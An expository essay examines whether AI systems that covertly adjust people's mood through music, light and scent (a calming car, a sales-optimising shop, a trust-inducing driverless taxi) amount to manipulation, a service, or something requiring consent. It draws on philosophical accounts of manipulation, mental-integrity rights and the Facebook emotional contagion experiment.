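# AI that changes mood and behaviour through music, light and scent: manipulation, service or a matter for consent

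## What ambient mood adjustment is and how it works

Ambient mood adjustment means changing the background of a place, such as its music, light, scent, temperature or airflow, to change how people there feel and often what they do. Shops, restaurants and hotels have done this for decades with fixed playlists and scents. In newer systems, software estimates how a particular person feels from signals such as facial expression, pulse or brain activity, alters the surroundings, and checks whether the feeling has changed. This can happen without an announcement, and the person may not notice it. People therefore disagree about whether to treat such systems as manipulation, a service, or something that requires prior consent.

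An ambient channel is a feature of the surroundings that affects people without needing their attention. Unlike a spoken warning, which works only if somebody listens, a warmer light can affect a passenger who is reading. In *Servicescapes* (1992), the marketing researcher Mary Jo Bitner listed temperature, lighting, noise, music and scent among these background conditions. She added that some conditions, such as infrasound (sound too low to hear), may have profound effects on people who cannot perceive them.

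### Feelings as two numbers

Software needs a way to represent feelings before it can steer them, and many systems use two numbers. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Arousal is how activated the person is, from drowsy to agitated, and researchers measure it by asking people or by recording signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, the psychologist James Russell (1980) had 36 students sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and found that the words fell around a circle, with pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°. "Happy" landed at about 8°, almost pure pleasure, and "excited" at about 49°, a fairly even mix of the two. "Angry" and "afraid" are in the unpleasant, high-arousal quarter, with "calm" and "relaxed" roughly opposite. Calming an angry driver therefore means raising valence and lowering arousal.

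The usual account of how surroundings affect behaviour comes from *An approach to environmental psychology* (1974), in which Mehrabian and Russell proposed that features of a place produce basic emotional responses, which in turn produce behaviour. Researchers call this the stimulus-organism-response model. For example, slow music (the stimulus) might lower the arousal of a person (the organism), who then perhaps lingers (the response). Mehrabian and Russell sorted responses into approach (staying, exploring, mixing with others) and avoidance.

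According to Bitner's summary of the research, people are drawn to pleasant places. Arousal also attracts them, but in an unpleasant place it makes them keener to leave or stay away. The same brisk song could make one customer stay and another leave. Reactions also depend on a person's mood on arrival, their plans, and whether they tend to seek or avoid stimulation. A fixed cue can't adjust to these differences, which gives designers a reason to sense how each person is reacting.

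The original model had a third dimension, dominance, which is how far a person feels in control of the situation. In a later co-written paper, Mehrabian maintained that describing any emotional state required all three. Many other researchers dropped dominance, partly because it explained little of the variation in people's ratings. Bakker, van der Voordt and colleagues (2014), in *Pleasure, Arousal, Dominance*, argued for bringing it back. They also showed that some researchers had used arousal to mean alertness and others bodily activity, which makes findings hard to compare. A system that tracks only valence and arousal can register that a passenger is calm and content, but not whether the passenger feels any control over the cabin.

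Surroundings also change what people believe. Bitner gives the example of a lawyer's office, where the furniture may affect whether a client thinks the lawyer is successful and trustworthy. Bitner expected this effect to be stronger for newcomers who have little other information. A passenger in a driverless car is in a similar position. In *When the Environment Becomes the Interface*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a simulated driverless car with different combinations of coloured light and scent. Ratings of the cabin environment predicted trust in the driving system, although neither light nor scent indicates how well a car brakes. The cabin ran through preset conditions and did not respond to anyone's state.

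### From mood music to closed loops

The commercial use of these ideas is called atmospherics, a term from the marketing scholar Philip Kotler's *Atmospherics as a Marketing Tool* (1973). Kotler argued that buyers respond to much more than the product, including the place where it is sold. He later described atmospherics, in *Be a Destination*, as the effort to design buying environments that produce "specific emotional effects" in order to make a purchase more likely.

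Muzak, an American company that George Owen Squier founded in 1934 to supply background music to businesses, had applied similar thinking to workers long before. In a scheme it called Stimulus Progression, its programmers arranged music in 15-minute blocks that grew gradually faster, louder and brassier to encourage people to work faster. Each block was followed by 15 minutes of silence, partly for technical reasons, though company-funded research also found that the silence limited listeners' fatigue. The scheme's target was output and its cue was tempo and volume, but it did not measure the people in the room, so the music sped up on schedule whether they were flagging or already frantic.

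A closed-loop system measures a person's state, changes the surroundings, then measures again and adjusts, much as a thermostat does with temperature. *How Can Mixed Reality Benefit From Physiologically-Adaptive Systems?* (2023) calls this design a "biocybernetic control loop", in which bodily signals drive an interaction towards a specific state. Many research systems do not complete this loop. *A Review of Behavioral Closed-Loop Paradigm from Sensing to Intervention* (2025), which covers technology for healthier eating, found that studies often build only some of the stages.

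Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, built a complete loop for music. One round runs like this:

1. Sensors on the listener's head record an electroencephalogram (EEG), a trace of the brain's electrical activity.
2. A neural network converts the trace into an estimate of valence and arousal, along with a short record of how both have been moving.
3. A language model retrieves relevant passages from a database of about 1,000 entries on music therapy and music psychology. From these it writes a plan that covers tempo, density of texture, changes in loudness, and the path that the listener's feelings should follow. A music generator turns the plan into sound.
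4. After the listener has heard the music, the software takes a new EEG reading and estimates valence and arousal again.
5. The software compares the new estimate with the desired state and sets a target for the next round.

The last step is simple arithmetic. If $e'_t$ is the latest estimate, $e^*$ the desired state and $\alpha$ a step size greater than 0 and no greater than 1, the next target is

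$$\tilde{e}_{t+1} = e'_t + \alpha\,(e^* - e'_t).$$

For arousal alone, on a scale from 1 to 9, the desired level might be 4 and the latest estimate 7. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target for the next piece of music is 5.5. If the estimate is then 5.8, the target for the piece after that is 4.9. A smaller $\alpha$ would lower the listener's arousal more gradually.

These adjustments depend on the system's estimate of a person's mood. When Zhang and colleagues tested the network on people outside its training data, it got valence right about 77% of the time and arousal about 72%. Roughly one reading in four was wrong, and a system that acts on a wrong reading may shift the person's mood in the wrong direction.

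In a pilot study, the full system raised valence by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.18 for a human-selected playlist, and left listeners slightly closer to the target level of arousal. Listeners rated its music as more helpful than the playlist but less natural. The system's gain over the playlist was modest, and the difference in valence was smaller than the spread within either condition. The before-and-after scores also came from EEG estimates, so any errors in them would carry over into the result.

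### What AI adds, and who picks the target

Some sensors need no contact with the body, so people may not know they are being monitored, as they would with an EEG headset. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (Braun, Weber and Alt, 2021), a review with two authors from BMW, described ways of estimating a driver's emotions from facial expression, voice, thermal images of the face, steering and acceleration. *MILD* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, cited work that estimates heart and breathing rates from ordinary video of the face. The 2021 review reported that detectors missed subtle or complex states and handled noisy data badly, and that critics had shown that the meaning of a facial expression depends heavily on context. Researchers often avoided the problem by inducing an emotion themselves or simulating the detection.

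Unlike a playlist or a scent diffuser on a timer, an AI system can sense individual people and adjust from moment to moment. Dash and Agres (2023), in *AI-Based Affective Music Generation Systems*, list the ability to tailor music to changes in a listener's state as one advantage of software that composes in real time. A system that records which cues affected which people can also learn to favour the ones that worked.

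This kind of learning needs a target, which someone has to choose. Dash and Agres treat choosing a target emotion as a separate component of a music system, and note that in some systems the user or the designer supplies it directly. According to Braun and colleagues, many researchers assume that the safe state for drivers is medium arousal with generally positive feelings. A car built on that assumption would calm an angry driver and make a drowsy one more alert.

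A shopkeeper might prefer to set a target for sales. Software could then try out songs and keep those that raised sales, without estimating anyone's feelings. In terms of the stimulus-organism-response model, it would use the response (spending) and skip the organism (the shopper's feelings). The equation above is the same no matter who chose $e^*$ or who gains from reaching it.

### What a person may fail to notice

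People often call ambient influence "unnoticed", and the word can refer to the cue, its effect or its purpose.

Scent is the obvious example of a cue that people can miss. *Are You on the Right Scent?*, from Baylor University's Keller Center, describes how researchers tested fragrances with a regional subsidiary of Germany's main railway company and found that most customers did not notice the scent even at the highest intensity.

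People usually notice music, but its effect on them is easier to miss. Bitner cites experiments in which the tempo of background music changed how fast people moved through a supermarket and how much they spent. A shopper could hear the music without connecting it to the length of their visit.

People can notice an ambient change and its effect on them without knowing its purpose. Bitner mentions a 7-Eleven store whose owners played "elevator music" to drive away young people who were hurting the store's image. The young people could hear the music and presumably knew they disliked it, but they may not have known that the owners had chosen it to make them leave.

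Full disclosure means telling people that a cue is present, what it is meant to do, and for whose benefit. With a sign that reads "this shop uses scent", customers would know about the cue but not its intended effect or purpose.

Closed loops measure people as well as influence them. *Physiologically Driven Storytelling* (Frey, Ostrin and colleagues, 2020) sorts systems that use bodily signals into four groups, based on whether people know that a system is measuring them and whether they know that it responds by affecting them.

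| | Knows that the system responds | Does not know that the system responds |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the measurement | Biofeedback: a reader does breathing exercises to move a story forward | Neuroadaptive systems: a textbook becomes easier when the reader's signals show strain |
| Does not know about the measurement | "Empowering users": a reader expects the story to have an effect but does not know how it adapts | "Deceiving users": the system reads and alters the person's state covertly |

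Frey and colleagues draw the first distinction slightly differently. They define "explicit" input as a signal that people change on purpose and "implicit" input as one that the system reads in the background. A driver who knows about the cabin camera but has stopped thinking about it is hard to classify under either version of the distinction. Frey and colleagues call the covert group the most controversial of the four and put it outside the ethical scope of their own project.

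The grid leaves out purpose. A customer might know about the cameras and that the music responds to them, yet believe the aim is comfort when it is sales. The grid also leaves out fixed cues, such as the railway's scent, which can influence people without measuring anyone.

### Three test cases and three treatments

The calming car is a private car that uses a camera to estimate the driver's pulse and expression. When these suggest anger or agitation, the car plays slower music and softens the cabin light without telling the driver. The owner may have turned the feature on once in a settings menu.

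A shop chooses its music with software designed to increase spending. The software estimates customers' mood from camera images, compares the songs played with sales, and plays more of the songs that coincide with higher sales. Customers hear the music, but nobody tells them how the shop chose it.

The reassuring taxi is driverless and uses scent and coloured light to make passengers trust it. It adjusts both when its sensors detect signs that a passenger is tense. Passengers cannot easily check for themselves how well it drives.

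One view is that such a system is manipulation, which wrongs people by bypassing or misusing their judgement, though philosophers disagree about what exactly makes such influence wrong. A second view is that it is a service that forms part of what the customer came for, like heating or a comfortable seat, and needs no more special permission than those do. A third is that the adjustment is acceptable if the person has agreed to it. Asking before every change of light would defeat the point of an ambient cue, so people would normally give standing consent, a single permission given in advance that covers later adjustments and that they can withdraw. These views can overlap, since a service may still need consent, and the lack of consent may be part of what makes an influence manipulative.

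## When unnoticed influence counts as manipulation

Whether the car, the shop or the taxi manipulates anyone depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about that. They usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. But plenty of harmless influence is also neither of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), written by Robert Noggle and last revised in March 2026, gives the example of dressing up for an interview. Smart clothes on one day are poor evidence of what a candidate is like the rest of the year, yet it would be odd to call wearing them manipulation. Pleasant music in a shop looks rather similar, so a useful test has to distinguish harmless influence, such as smart clothes, from manipulation, such as a guilt trip.

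### Four tests

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. A shopper who hears the music can therefore still be covertly influenced if she is unaware of its effect on her.

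Some manipulation happens in plain sight, such as nagging or peer pressure, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open cases are failed attempts at concealment, but a teenager nagging for a phone doesn't seem to be trying to hide anything. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects on moral grounds that if manipulation ends once people see it, the job of stopping it shifts towards the victims, who must learn to spot it.

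In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2015) defines an effort to influence people's choices as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. The effort does not have to be secret. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would include a friend who described an option in a cheerful voice. Sunstein also limits manipulation to intentional efforts to affect choices. This excludes cold weather, which has no intentions, and taking somebody to lunch to cheer them up without trying to affect what they decide.

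Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, doubt that tests of this kind can work if most people choose by intuition and feeling. Sunstein accepts that many choices have causes the chooser never reflects on. On his account, influence becomes manipulation when people can justly complain that someone denied them a fair chance to decide for themselves, so much depends on what makes such a complaint just.

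On Noggle's own account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires, attention or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what is most relevant, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause. In a 2025 book Noggle extended the idea to other mistakes, including giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. Philosophers disagree about whose standards matter. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes Noggle's version as relying on the norms that the influencer endorses, while the philosopher Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. A salesman who sincerely believes in a useless product could be a manipulator by Hanna's standard but not by Noggle's.

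Klenk proposes a test for manipulation that does not require the influencer to have norms of its own, which software may lack. Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose method is not explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the person. The manipulator need not want to mislead anyone, but is indifferent to whether the method shows people a reason to do what the manipulator wants. One way to apply the test is to compare what the influencer did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The "aim" can be a function rather than an intention, as with a recommender system that selects whatever holds people's attention. Klenk concedes that "revealing reasons" needs a more exact definition, and that the test may class all generative AI as manipulative.

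Passing or failing one of these tests does not settle whether an act is wrong on balance. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location has manipulated him, but few people would object. A common view holds that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that other considerations can outweigh this presumption or sometimes cancel it.

### Can a mood be mistaken?

Noggle's standard for emotions is easiest to apply when the emotion is about something. Fear of a dog, for example, is fitting if the dog is dangerous. The standard is harder to apply to moods, because a person can feel cheerful or on edge about nothing in particular, and there may then be nothing for the mood to fit. If moods cannot be fitting or unfitting, changing one is not a fault in itself, and any fault must lie in how the mood affects the person's beliefs, attention and desires.

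Alternatively, a mood can suit someone's circumstances as a whole. Unease makes sense in a taxi that keeps drifting out of its lane, even if the passenger can't say what is bothering her. On this view, a scent that made her serene would put her in the wrong mood before she had formed any belief about the taxi.

A system that tracks only valence and arousal cannot detect whether a person has good cause for a feeling. A driver furious at someone who overtook recklessly and a driver furious for no reason may produce the same readings and get the same music.

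Changing a mood without giving a reason does not always distort judgement. Sleep and food change moods every day, and people often think better afterwards. The more useful question is whether the person now responds better or worse to the reasons that bear on the decision. Hanna's account of manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, requires that the influencer use non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse.

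Even so, the standards can conflict within one person. Music that calms the first driver may remove anger that is entirely appropriate. But if the anger keeps her attention on the driver who overtook her instead of the road, the music improves her attention. The philosopher Anne Barnhill would limit manipulation to influence that causes lapses typically not in the person's own interest, so the car's music probably wouldn't count. Sunstein thinks this excludes too much, since a salesman can manipulate somebody into buying a car she ends up enjoying.

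### Verdicts on the three cases

The table applies the four tests to the calming car, the selling shop and the reassuring taxi. It also includes a second version of the shop, with a sign saying that cameras estimate customers' moods and software picks music to make them spend more.

| Test | Calming car | Selling shop | Shop with the sign | Reassuring taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Doubtful | Yes | No, if customers take the sign in | Yes |
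| Too little reflection | Unclear | Yes, to a degree | Yes, perhaps to a lesser degree | Yes |
| Faulty mental state | Usually not | Depends on the purchase | Depends on the purchase | Depends on how safe the taxi is, or how safe its operator thinks it is |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests give the most conflicting results for the car. An owner who switched the feature on can easily work out why the music has slowed, but someone who has borrowed the car may not. Even for the borrower, Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation may not fully apply, because they distinguish influences that exploit a weakness from those that try to correct one, and a car that calms an enraged driver is correcting a weakness.

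A car that makes its driver more patient could still do her the harm that Susser and colleagues attribute to well-meant manipulation. They imagine someone who suddenly loses a lifelong bad habit and is pleased, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. A driver who takes credit for patience that the car produced understands herself a little less well than before. Whether she is also less autonomous is disputed. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be the target of manipulation and remain fully autonomous, and that any claim of lost autonomy needs empirical evidence.

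Sunstein's lunch example does not quite excuse the car, because the car is meant to make driving safer as well as the driver happier. But much of driving is automatic, and Sunstein leaves open whether it is manipulation to change judgements that should be automatic without engaging the person's reasoning. If calming the driver helps her think, the complaint that the car has bypassed her judgement is weak.

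Klenk's test gives the strongest grounds for calling the car manipulative. A car designed to reveal reasons would tell the driver that she was too close to the vehicle in front, whereas this one plays slower music because it is effective at calming her. Calm may help her notice reasons that are already there, such as the brake lights ahead, but the music would calm her just as well on an empty road. If this is manipulation, it is hard to see what is wrong with it, which suggests that the test is too broad to settle by itself whether an influence is wrong.

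The shop case differs because there may be nobody who intended a trick. Klenk describes a close parallel in automated A/B testing, where software tries out versions of a web page and adopts the most effective one, even if it works by misleading people. The site's owner only wanted more sales. Some philosophers would say that such software manipulates in a looser sense, and others would blame the designer for not taking enough care. Blaming the owner seems right for the shop, since the owner set spending as the target and let the software play any song that increased it.

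How serious the manipulation is depends partly on how it affects customers. For Sunstein, the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and when the influence bypasses people's judgement. The shop is self-interested, but whether its influence bypasses customers' judgement is an empirical question. On Noggle's account, it also matters whether the customer makes a mistake. A customer who feels cheerful and buys a jumper she likes has made no obvious mistake, but she has made one if the music wears down her resolve and she buys something she had decided not to buy.

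The sign changes the verdict only on the hidden-influence test, and only if customers take it in, because they can then allow for the music when they decide. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing technology they are used to, and that a notice is not enough unless people understand who is influencing them, how and why. For Klenk, the sign makes little difference. It gives customers a reason to be wary, but the music still gives them no reason to buy the jumper.

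### Scent, music and the ethics of selling

In Barnhill's example of ambient manipulation, an estate agent fills a house with the scent of freshly baked cookies before a viewing, and the buyers know why. Klenk uses the case against the hidden-influence account, because the tactic seems manipulative even though neither the scent nor its purpose is secret. The scent is no reason to buy the house, since it will be gone before the buyers move in.

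The agent could reply that everybody expects this kind of influence. Sunstein makes some allowance for such expectations, because people know that a car company wants to sell cars, and conventions permit advertisements that do not exactly appeal to deliberation. The practice is still just as manipulative, though these expectations make it more acceptable.

Shop music and scent also raise an older question in business ethics, whether advertising that does not inform is manipulative. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued in the 1980s that it can be. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy, and in 1997 Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate its power. Both arguments also apply to ambient cues, and if the cues barely affect anyone, the case against the shop is weaker. But people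 can usually recognise an advertisement as an attempt to sell something. They may mistake a faint scent in a doorway for the smell of a clean floor, or not notice it at all, as happened with most of the German railway customers in the fragrance trial.

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship. Those terms depend on the context. Customers expect a shop to try to sell them things, whereas taxi passengers depend on the operator for their safety and have little information beyond what the operator shows them.

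That dependence makes the reassuring taxi troubling, because Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings of a cabin predicted their trust in the driving system. A passenger who trusts a taxi because it smells nice may stop watching the road or decide to ride again, and both decisions deserve some thought. An operator who wanted to reveal reasons for trust or caution could display the taxi's safety record, or use a light that changed colour when the car's detection was uncertain. The scent and light in the test case respond to the passenger's tension instead, so they would be just as soothing in a taxi that drove badly.

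For Noggle, much depends on whether the taxi is safe. The scent removes an unfitting emotion if the taxi is safe and the passenger is needlessly afraid, but a fitting one if the taxi is unsafe. An operator who sincerely but wrongly believed the taxi to be safe would not be manipulating the passenger on Noggle's version, but would be on an objective one. The philosopher Massimo Renzo would object even if the taxi were safe, because for him manipulation includes getting people to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

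### No room is neutral

Every room has some level of light and sound, so a shop will influence its customers whatever it does. Its owner might conclude that choosing the influence deliberately cannot be wrong. Richard Thaler and Sunstein made a related argument for nudges, which steer people without force by changing how their options are presented. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it might as well be the healthy food. Susser and colleagues think even this arrangement is plausibly manipulative, though they allow that its benefits might justify it.

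People cannot escape unintended influences on their choices, but this does not by itself justify adding intended ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and is bound to bump into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this deliberate bump.

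The story shows that inevitability is no excuse, but not that choosing a cue for its effect is wrong. The bump is wrong mainly because of what it does to the rival. A passenger who used the same crush to steady a stranger would have done nothing wrong, and a café owner who picks quiet music so that customers can hear each other seems closer to that passenger than to Jones. The shop's owner has to explain what the music is for and whom it helps, just as if silence had been an option.

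It also matters which parts of the system are unavoidable. A shop must have some level of sound and light, but it does not have to point cameras at its customers, estimate their moods and compare the songs played with sales. The argument that no environment is neutral therefore applies to the sound and lighting themselves, but does not justify the sensing or the optimisation, which the owner could switch off.

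Sensing a person's state can turn a harmless message into an exploitative one. Susser and colleagues see little to worry about when a health website displays a doctor's contact details, but they would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisements shown only to people suspected of having depression, at the hours when those people were thought to feel worst. Similarly, a shop with a fixed playlist plays the same song to alert and exhausted customers, but a shop that can recognise exhaustion could save its most effective song until a customer's resistance is low.

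Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, describes "intellimorphic environments", surroundings that adapt to each person in real time. In the paper's example, customers in a shop wear augmented-reality glasses, which blend computer-generated images into their view. Software that knew a customer's tastes and finances could make the aisle with the expensive products look slightly brighter, or put up a virtual barrier to keep her from going another way. It would form a feedback loop, adjusting what she saw according to her reactions to serve a sponsor's goal. Rosenberg suggests banning real-time feedback loops that AI uses to become more persuasive.

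Rosenberg presents an argument rather than trial results, and part of it depends on the glasses. Ordinary ceiling lights and loudspeakers reach everyone in the aisle, so a shop using them can adapt to the crowd but hardly to each customer. A taxi with one passenger can adapt to that person, so Rosenberg's worry fits the taxi better than the shop. The calming car also adapts to one person, but Rosenberg objects to loops that serve somebody else's goal, not to altering people's surroundings for their own benefit.

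Optimisation makes the purpose of the influence easier to establish. A shopkeeper who picks records by hand may have several motives that outsiders can only guess at, but software that optimises must have an explicit target, which an auditor could look up. If the target is spending, the software keeps songs because they increase spending, whether or not they help customers see a reason to buy, which is the indifference Klenk describes.

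## When adjusting mood is a service, and when it needs consent

Someone who puts on quiet music before a difficult drive is changing her own mood on purpose, and nobody would call that manipulation. If she asks a friend to pick the music, she still gets what she wanted. On the service view, a car that picks the music does the same job as the friend.

The argument holds even if the driver doesn't notice each change. People delegate many tasks because they don't want to supervise them, and a request to dim the lights could distract her from the road. She may not realise how tense she has become, so a system that waited for her to ask might never act.

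Some supporters would go further and treat choosing one's own mental states as a right. The Nautilus interview *Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights* describes "cognitive liberty" as including both a positive right to choose one's mental experiences and protection from manipulation. If people have such a right, a ban on the calming car would violate the right of a driver who wants one.

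### What makes it a service

The comparison with a helpful friend holds only if the system aims for the mood the user wants. A driver may want to be calm on the way home and alert on the way to work, and after a funeral she may not want the car to adjust her mood at all. *From Regulation to Support* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of technologies that intervene in people's emotions in care settings. Most of these technologies aimed to reduce negative feelings and increase positive ones. Liu and colleagues warn that systems built to "fix" feelings can treat a reasonable reaction as a fault, since a patient's frustration, for example, may lead him to press for better treatment. A car that aims for calm by default therefore needs to let the driver choose a different mood or turn the adjustment off.

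The provider must also not benefit when the user ends up worse off. Ordinary profit is fine. A carmaker that charges for a calming feature does well if drivers like it, whereas a shop that uses music to increase spending also profits from purchases that customers regret. This condition can fail long after the sale. If a coffee chain began paying the carmaker to make drivers feel like stopping, the driver would no longer be the only customer, though the sensors and music might stay the same.

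Finally, the user must be able to inspect the system and stop it. *Designing for Affective Augmentation* (El Ali, 2023) describes a prototype that applied warmth, cold and vibration to 20 people while they watched news videos. The stimulation did not change how positive or negative they found the news, and they were more comfortable without it. Some felt that it threatened their control over their emotional reactions, but some thought it could help neutralise negative feelings if they could control it. El Ali suspects that people might have given the threat little thought if the interviews had not prompted them to reflect. The study was small and the device touched the body, so it is only a rough guide to music and light. A car could offer some of the same control by logging what it changed and why, so that the driver could read the log after parking.

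The calming car can meet all three conditions. The selling shop fails the first two, because the owner chose the target and can profit from customers' mistakes. The reassuring taxi is closer to a service when a passenger asks for a relaxing ride, but its operator gains from her trust whether or not that trust is warranted.

### Why a benefit may not be enough

Making someone feel better can wrong them. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, imagines a gloomy man called Lucien who refuses to see a counsellor. While Lucien sleeps, his housemate passes a small electric current through his brain, which lifts his mood for a week and has no other effects. Douglas thinks this wrongs Lucien, and varies the details of the case to find out why.

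In one version, a tumour causes the gloom, so Lucien has no control over it to lose. In another, the current only brightens dreams that he never remembers, so it does not interfere with his reasoning. Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien in every version, and that the bodily intrusion doesn't explain all of the wrong. He thinks the best explanation is that people have a right against interference with their minds, which they can waive by consenting.

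Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, set out reasons for such a right but say they are not convinced that the case for it succeeds. They compare two well-meaning baristas who secretly medicate a customer's coffee, one with a mild antidepressant and the other with a mild asthma drug. The bodily interference is similar, but the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a further way. They also argue that the usual reasons for giving people control over their bodies, such as self-ownership and autonomy, apply to minds as well. Existing bodily rights may not cover every case, because a magnetic field can alter brain activity without anyone touching the person.

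Music and light reach the mind through the senses, which makes them harder to judge than drugs or electric currents. In another version of Lucien's story, the housemate plays a sound like the buzz of a lamp that was on when Lucien received good news, and some of that euphoria enters his dream. Douglas finds it plausible that this too is mental interference. But wearing perfume on a date can also produce feelings without engaging reasoning, and it seems harmless.

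The 2024 paper does not settle where that boundary lies. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), Douglas now holds that the right covers actions that significantly alter mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. The calming car's music would work whether or not the driver had good reason to be angry, so whether it infringes the right depends largely on whether the change is significant.

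The distinction between chemicals and surroundings may matter less than it seems. In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Douglas describes two imaginary prisons. One superintendent releases a visible, odourless spray that acts on the brain to reduce aggressive impulses. The other paints the corridors a soothing green, with the same result. Both announce their plans, and prisoners can avoid the effect only by extreme measures, such as wearing a gas mask or keeping their eyes shut.

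Many people would object to the spray but not to the paint. Douglas argues that the effects on the prisoners' minds don't easily explain this difference, because neither measure gives them a reason to be calm. The spray enters their bodies, but that is a separate objection. Someone persuaded by the comparison could become less worried about sprays or more worried about paint.

A scent that works through smell resembles the green walls, even though molecules enter the nose. But if an ingredient acts on the brain whether or not people can smell it, the scent is closer to the spray, and the taxi operator would need a much better justification for using it.

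The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, whom Douglas quotes, think people may design their shops as they like, even if this deliberately changes visitors' minds. They add that this freedom has to be balanced against visitors' right to be free from interference. Douglas doubts that owning the shop settles much, because someone still has to explain which ways of changing a visitor's mind go too far.

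Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, argues that the human right to mental integrity should cover significant interference, whether or not it is harmful or acts directly on the brain. This threshold would exclude trivial influences, but its level is unsettled. The European Court of Human Rights has treated even a cheek swab taken without consent as an interference with bodily integrity, and a similarly low threshold for minds could include much background music.

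Ligthart also thinks people implicitly consent to many everyday influences, for example by reading the news or going into a crowded pub. This is convincing because people are generally aware of these influences. It is much less convincing for a scent that nobody notices, or for music that customers hear without knowing software chose it in response to their faces.

### The Facebook experiment

Consent to mood experiments became a public controversy in 2014, when *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed one group fewer posts containing positive words in their News Feeds, the main page of friends' posts, and showed another group fewer containing negative words. Depending on the user, each post of the targeted kind had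 a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these effects was tiny (d = 0.02). Users also wrote about 3% fewer words overall when Facebook hid positive posts. Word counts measure mood only indirectly, so the experiment showed a small change in what people wrote more clearly than a change in how they felt.

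Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Skepchick's *Facebook's Unethical Research Project* quoted a passage from the policy that listed "research" among several internal uses of people's data but did not mention that the company might try to alter their emotions. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the outrage over the experiment came mainly from the lack of any consent beyond the standard terms of service and the lack of meaningful ethical review by outsiders.

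Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most instances under the US rules for research on people. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow those rules. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that the project fell outside its review programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that the data collection might not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out.

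Facebook had to leave some posts out of the News Feed, because people's friends produced more than anyone could read. But it did not have to select posts by emotional content to find out whether that would change people's emotions. A defender of Facebook could point out that the feed had always been filtered, and that the company continually tested changes to the filter and few users complained about those tests. This is the argument that no environment is neutral, and it has the same weakness here as in the shop.

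The average effect was probably too slight to count as significant interference with mental integrity, so it is hard to explain the anger that way. A better explanation is that Facebook experimented on people without telling them or giving them a chance to refuse. A shop does something similar whenever its software plays customers a new song to see whether they spend more.

### What valid consent requires

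Consent changes what people owe each other. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives the example of a friend who lends out a car. This releases the borrower from an obligation not to take it, though taking it might still be wrong overall. Similarly, a driver who switches on her car's calming feature can't later complain that it changed the music without permission, but she can still complain if it works badly.

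Valid consent requires information. Psychotherapy is a useful comparison because it changes feelings largely through what people hear and think. *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?*, by Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025), notes that writers discuss the need for consent much less often for psychological treatments than for medical ones. Still, according to *Attitudes About Informed Consent*, therapists should tell potential patients about a treatment's nature, effectiveness, duration, common side effects and any costs. A carmaker could reasonably tell drivers which signals the car reads, what it may change, what mood it aims for, who benefits, and how often it misjudges people.

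Consent must also be voluntary, so a person who refuses should not lose something unrelated. A driver who loses her navigation system when she declines mood sensing has not had a fair choice.

Permission for one purpose does not extend to another. *Informed Consent*, an article on medical practice, explains that a patient who enters a doctor's room and describes a problem implicitly agrees to a routine examination, but not to invasive tests or risky procedures. By analogy, a customer who enters a café accepts that music may be playing, but hardly agrees to let cameras estimate her mood. A passenger who accepts "comfort settings" in a taxi has not agreed to let the operator raise her trust in the taxi's driving.

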